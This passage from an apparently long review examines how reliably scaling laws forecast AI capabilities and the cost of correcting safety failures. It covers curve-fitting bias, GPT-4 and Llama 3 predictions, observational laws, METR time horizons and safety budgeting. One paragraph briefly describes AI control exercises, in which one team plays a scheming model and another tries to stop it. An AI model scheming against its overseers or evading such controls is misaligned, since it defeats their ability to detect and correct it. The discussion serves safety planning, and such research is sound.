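|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 3,981 | 56% | 0.89 |
| 10^6 | 100,000 | 15.8 million | 99% | 1.20 |

A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 has a slope of 0.61. It fits well, explaining 99% of the variation and missing no point by more than about 20%. At N = 10^6, however, it predicts a burden of about 420,000, while the true value is 15.9 million, 38 times as high. The true curve's local slope passes 1, the most that a safety budget proportional to N can keep up with, at an N of about 2,700. That is less than three times the size of the largest model in the fit.

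Leaving out hidden risks can make a fitted line underestimate the scaling exponent even more. In a toy model with invented exponents, Canale fitted a line to the visible failures on small models. The slope was 0.39 below the exponent that all failures eventually approach. Of that gap, 0.24 came from the curve's bend and 0.15 from a hidden risk that grew faster than the visible ones. If the hidden risks grew most slowly, leaving them out wouldn't necessarily lower the estimate.

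The same arithmetic applies to loss, where the terms fall and the slowest one eventually dominates. Hoffmann's floor E is a term with an exponent of zero. With unlimited data, the total loss in his formula falls with a local slope of 0.107 at 100 million parameters and 0.059 at one billion. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 lies between them, as expected from a straight line fitted to a slowly flattening curve. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

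Canale's result holds when every term is positive and has a fixed exponent, and the burdens are summed. Terms that level off can reverse the bias. Suppose a test can reveal at most 1,000 failures, and the count is 1,000N/(N + 1,000). The local slope on log-log axes is almost 1 at N = 1, 0.5 at N = 1,000 and 0.001 at N = 10^6. A straight line on those axes through the counts at N = 1 and N = 1,000 predicts about 250,000 failures at N = 10^6, but the actual count is about 999. A risk that disappears in larger models can also make a fit on small ones too pessimistic.

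Canale therefore recommends reporting the slope between the largest model sizes alongside the overall fit. Slopes that rise with size suggest a mixture, while falling slopes suggest saturation or some other change in behaviour. The slope between two neighbouring sizes is noisy, however. The rising slopes in Canale's Qwen2.5 results are consistent with a mixture, but the smallest model's loss of ability may explain part of the rise.

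### No theory of the exponent for safety

These theories explain how loss scales by deriving the exponent from quantities researchers can at least try to measure, such as the dimension of the data or the frequency of skills. The number of examples needed to correct sycophancy has no obvious equivalent. The dimension of the data wouldn't work, because Sharma and Kaplan define it for a particular task as well as a dataset, so a new safety target could have a different dimension. Their argument also concerns the error a model reaches, not the training needed to reach a fixed error.

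Recent work on task scores has also moved away from explaining them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can describe tasks whose scores may improve, level off or get worse, and trains a neural network to extrapolate accuracy instead. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. It is useful for forecasting, but it gives no reason to expect a trend to continue for kinds of models it wasn't trained on.

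The square-root law for preference data comes closest to a theory of an alignment method, but it gives only the shape of the curve, and experiments are needed to find its height.

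## Forecasts checked against later models, and what reliable laws would allow

Without a theory of the exponent, the best reason to trust a scaling law for the next model is that similar laws correctly predicted the results of earlier models. This record is stronger evidence if it consists of advance predictions, made before anyone knew the results, rather than backtests, in which a researcher hides known results from the fit and then predicts them. Backtests are easy to run, but someone who already has the answers can keep adjusting the formula, the tasks or the cutoff until the match looks good.

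### Developers' predictions for their own models

The best-known advance predictions are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One of them was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

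The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Here OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

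The law covers only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can predict how an existing ability improves but not when a new one appears. It also predicts an average of logarithms rather than an ordinary score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a percentage gives 30%. OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the predictions, so outsiders can't check when it made them.

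OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Meta forecast its flagship model's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge test over a similar distance, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The small models used up to 10^22 training operations, and the flagship, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as many. Meta used the two-step method, with an S-shaped curve for the second step, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

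Bhagia's team had been off by about 17% on the same test, even though it extrapolated much less far. Meta had an advantage in the second step because it could add its older Llama 2 models to the fit. The largest of these took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train, so the S-shaped curve had to extend to only about 45 times that compute. The result may also have been easy to predict. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a large error in the first step barely changes the predicted accuracy. Meta shows the result for only this benchmark and doesn't say when it fixed the forecast, so its forecast is weaker evidence than OpenAI's predictions.

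In February 2023, an outside forecaster predicted GPT-4's properties from scaling laws and public facts about GPT-3, without knowing the training recipe as its developers did. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster says the approach's biggest limitation was that it neglected algorithmic advances.

### Placing public models on shared axes

Outsiders can avoid part of this problem by measuring ability instead of compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They looked for weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. One sum, which they interpret as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, for reasoning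 and programming, raised this to about 97%.

Their law has two parts:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

score on a new test = σ(β × S + a)

S is a model's position on the ability axes and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to a model family f and describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The constants β and a belong to the test and are the same for every family. Suppose that in two families S rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, but S is 0.5 higher in the second at equal compute. A model from the second family then has the same S as one from the first that used 3.2 times the compute, so the law predicts the same test scores for both.

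For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part to 47 weaker models and predicted 30 stronger ones. They did this for tasks that Wei and Tay's team had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The ability axes were much better than compute at predicting where scores would start rising sharply. For arithmetic, the team had to leave more of the strong models out of the fit, because many models below the usual cutoff already scored close to 100%. They also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

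The best evidence came later from Ruan and colleagues, who published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up. Anyone could verify that this test was done in advance, which was not true of OpenAI's.

However, applying the law requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. The law is most useful for predicting the result of an expensive test from cheap ones. To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer also needs θ_f and ν_f for the new family, and any change in the recipe can alter them.

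### Fine-tuning to see an ability early

None of these methods works well when every available model scores at chance. A smoother metric doesn't always help either. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, saw sudden improvements on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they scored models by the probability of the right answer.

Their solution relies on the fact that a model which can't yet do a task from a few examples in its prompt may manage it after fine-tuning. They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

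score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Fine-tuning on more examples moves the threshold to weaker models, which have a higher loss. With D examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

The team fine-tuned many checkpoints on datasets of different sizes and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

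Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The last column converts the distance into time, using an estimate cited by Kim and colleagues that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year.

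| Task | Compute of the first model with the ability, relative to the best model in the fit | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

At the same pace, OpenAI's thousandfold distance would correspond to five years. But a developer that uses ten times the compute for its next model would pass all four thresholds in one step. One forecast on GSM8K failed, even though another made with weaker models succeeded. These are also backtests, and the team compared several formulas on the same tasks it used to validate the method.

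A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. The team made one forecast for a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS, whose problems LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats corresponds to 4.6 times the parameters, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly three times, so a forecast could count as successful and still be wrong by almost that factor about the model size at which an ability appears. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2.

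To use the method on a dangerous ability, a developer would have to collect examples of it and train models to perform it. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

### Backtests from 2025 and 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting scores on six benchmarks. Using 38 models in all, they fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a Chatbot Arena rating or Ruan's measure of general ability, then predicted scores from that. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

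| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from release date. But when the team predicted the scores of all newer models, not just the record-setting ones, starting from compute gave an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date. This makes sense because the best models of any month tend to use the most compute and the newest methods, so their release date reflects both, while an ordinary model released in the same month may be large or small. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made years ahead would be.

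Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, they predicted that a simple agent would score 54% and the best one 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%.

The first of these forecasts is hard to score because SWE-bench Verified is flawed. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) covers an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI released in February 2026. At least 59% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The problems with flawed tests make up about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an honest agent could score at most about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

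In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest backtest, using thousands of public models, most of them fine-tuned after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score at each level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether each curve held for models from the following months.

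On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. That margin is large, because only 2% of models should be above the curve, and an error of 2 points could mean twice as many. The curve's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The team tested only new models whose compute was within the range of the fit, so the results show that the curve is stable over time but not that it extrapolates to larger models.

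The curve for competition mathematics kept moving. In a separate fit by size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach 3% at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figure rose from 15% to 52%. This may be partly because newer models of this size train on more text and so use more compute. Parameter count alone would have predicted mathematics scores very poorly.

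### Trends over time

Forecasters can also ignore model size and compute and extrapolate a trend over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Growth has been steady since the change, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend of about 8 points a year would have been about 14 points too low after two years.

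METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. The faster rate means 17-fold growth in a year, and the slower one less than fourfold. The tasks also can't measure the most recent models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours. New results can therefore hardly confirm or refute the trend until METR has longer tasks.

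Even a perfectly steady trend in time isn't a law in compute. Suppose compute grows by g factors of ten each year, each factor of ten adds b points to an index, and better methods add m points a year. Then

yearly gain = b × g + m

If compute grows fourfold a year, g is 0.6. A gain of 15 points a year is consistent with all of these cases:

| Points from better methods each year (invented) | Points from ten times the compute | Yearly gain if compute stops growing |
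|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 12 |

The rows give the same line on a plot against time, but they imply different results if a developer trains a model ten times as large with today's methods, or if compute growth slows. Release date can be the better predictor, as it was in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests, without helping to predict what happens in either case.

People's forecasts have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially. The 2021 forecast for MMLU was 63.4% by June 2023, but OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 that March.

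### From an exponent to a forecast

Suppose that a developer plans a model 1,000 times as large as its current one, and that the fitted laws for transfer and correction hold up to that size.

With Hernandez's exponent of 0.38, pretraining would be equivalent to about 14 times (1,000^0.38) as much fine-tuning data as before. An error of 0.05 in the exponent, in either direction, would change this to about 10 or 20 times. With Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095, measured on English text, the 14-fold gain would lower the loss by about 22%.

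For correction on the spam task, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.60, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Correcting the larger model would therefore take about 63 times as much compute, with a range from 18 to 219 times.

That range reflects only the uncertainty in the slope. It rests on the assumptions that the current model's burden is known exactly and that the line stays straight. The exponent comes from models whose sizes span a factor of 340, so a thousandfold extrapolation covers a wider span than the data. If the slope rises to about 1, as it may have for risky dispositions in the largest Qwen2.5 model, the multiplier is 1,000, far outside the range.

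In general, an error e in the exponent multiplies or divides the forecast by (growth in size)^e:

| Error in the exponent | 10 times as large | 100 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Published constants can hide errors of this kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the best number of training tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is training compute in operations, and reports a result of 16.55 trillion for the flagship model. The printed constants give about 10.5 trillion. An exponent of 0.538 would give about the stated figure, so a difference of 0.008 changes the answer by almost 60%. The effect is this large because the exponent is applied to a very large number, 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

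### Budgeting and thresholds

A wide range can still be good enough for a decision. The table shows the correction's projected share of the safety budget after thousandfold growth, relative to its share today.

| Safety budget | Exponent 0.42 | Exponent 0.60 | Exponent 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to size | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Grows as the square root of size | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
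| Stays the same | 18 | 63 | 219 |

If the budget grows in proportion to model size, the correction takes a smaller share of it for every exponent in the interval, so a more precise exponent wouldn't change the plan. If the budget grows as the square root of size, the developer can't tell whether the correction will take a smaller share than it does now or seven times as much. Scaling up in stages helps because the multiplier for a model ten times as large is only between 2.6 and 6.0, and the developer can measure the burden again before going further.

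Reliable forecasts would also let a developer decide in advance which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI gives this as a reason for forecasting, and said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for more abilities before training large models. The safety margin depends on the forecast error. Suppose certain safeguards must be ready once a model scores 50% on a test of some dangerous skill, and the typical error is 8 points, as in Pimpale's best backtest. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, a developer who prepares the safeguards only when the forecast reaches 42% will be too late about one time in six. Starting at 34% cuts that to about one in forty. Since forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, the real margin should probably be larger.

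A registered forecast can also warn a developer that a scaling law has stopped holding. If the new model's result falls well outside the predicted range, the developer learns this before relying on the law for the next model.

### Choosing methods that improve with compute

Slopes could also guide the choice between safety methods. Suppose method A needs 100 × N^0.8 units of effort and method B needs 1,000 × N^0.4, where N is model size in arbitrary units. A needs less effort at every size up to 300, but at N = 1,000 it needs about 25,000 units and B about 16,000. A developer who compared the two only on small models would choose A, which is the wrong choice for large models.

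*The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, argues generally for preferring methods like B. It builds on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use growing compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. The essay argues that if AI systems improve mainly through compute, safety methods should improve with compute too. One of its examples is debate, where a longer exchange between models should give a judge more reason to trust the result. Another is AI control, where one team plays a scheming model and another tries to stop it, and longer play gives a better estimate of how often the scheming would succeed.

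The essay also requires the method to be safe in the limit of unlimited compute. Overoptimisation shows why this condition matters. A commenter on the essay suggests that RLHF also improves with compute, citing Gao's results for larger reward models. But this holds only if the compute goes into the reward model rather than into optimising ever harder against it.

Another exchange in the comments distinguishes this property from scalable oversight, which aims to extend human supervision to systems more capable than people. These methods may or may not improve with compute. In Engels's oversight games, adding steps to a chain of overseers could lower the chance of success.

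To apply the criterion, a developer needs measured slopes for the competing methods. Ranking options takes less precision than forecasting each one. Patel and colleagues used small models to rank 25 pretraining datasets for a billion-parameter model, and matched the accuracy of ordinary small-scale testing with about 1/10,000 of the compute. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict, correctly, that writing out the reasoning on mathematics problems would gain more from scale than taking a vote among several written-out answers.

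The ranking is least reliable when the lines cross beyond the data. In the example of methods A and B, the exponents differ by 0.4 and the lines cross at N = 316. If the true difference is 0.3, they cross at about N = 2,150, and if it is 0.5, they cross at N = 100.

### When the method or the risk changes

A serious objection to all these uses is that a fit describes one way of building models, and developers keep changing how they build them. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new recipe or architecture could raise the score attainable with the same compute. They propose fitting a new curve when too many models score above the old one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their forecasts almost entirely to models that improved through more pretraining. They warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use more compute while answering, could make progress faster than predicted.

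The direction of the change matters for safety. The old fit overestimates the burden if someone invents a better correction method, and the developer then sets aside too much money. But if a new way of training makes faults harder to remove, the fit underestimates the burden, and the developer may not find out until the larger model is finished.

A scaling law might last longer if it used measured ability instead of compute. Ability rose with compute at different rates across the 21 model families Ruan and colleagues studied, yet one curve relating ability to test score fit them all, and it also fit the 20 newer models. A change of recipe may therefore break a law based on compute without breaking one based on ability. Canale's definition of burden allows N to be a measure of ability, although the experiments used parameter count. But all 20 newer models came out before o1, so Ruan and colleagues'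 check doesn't cover the change that worried Pimpale's team.

Measuring ability doesn't help with a risk that small models don't have at all, because the developer has no failures to count or corrections to time, and so no data to fit. A new risk adds a term of unknown size and exponent to Canale's total burden. A developer can reserve some of the budget for it, but can't work out how much from the exponents of the other risks.
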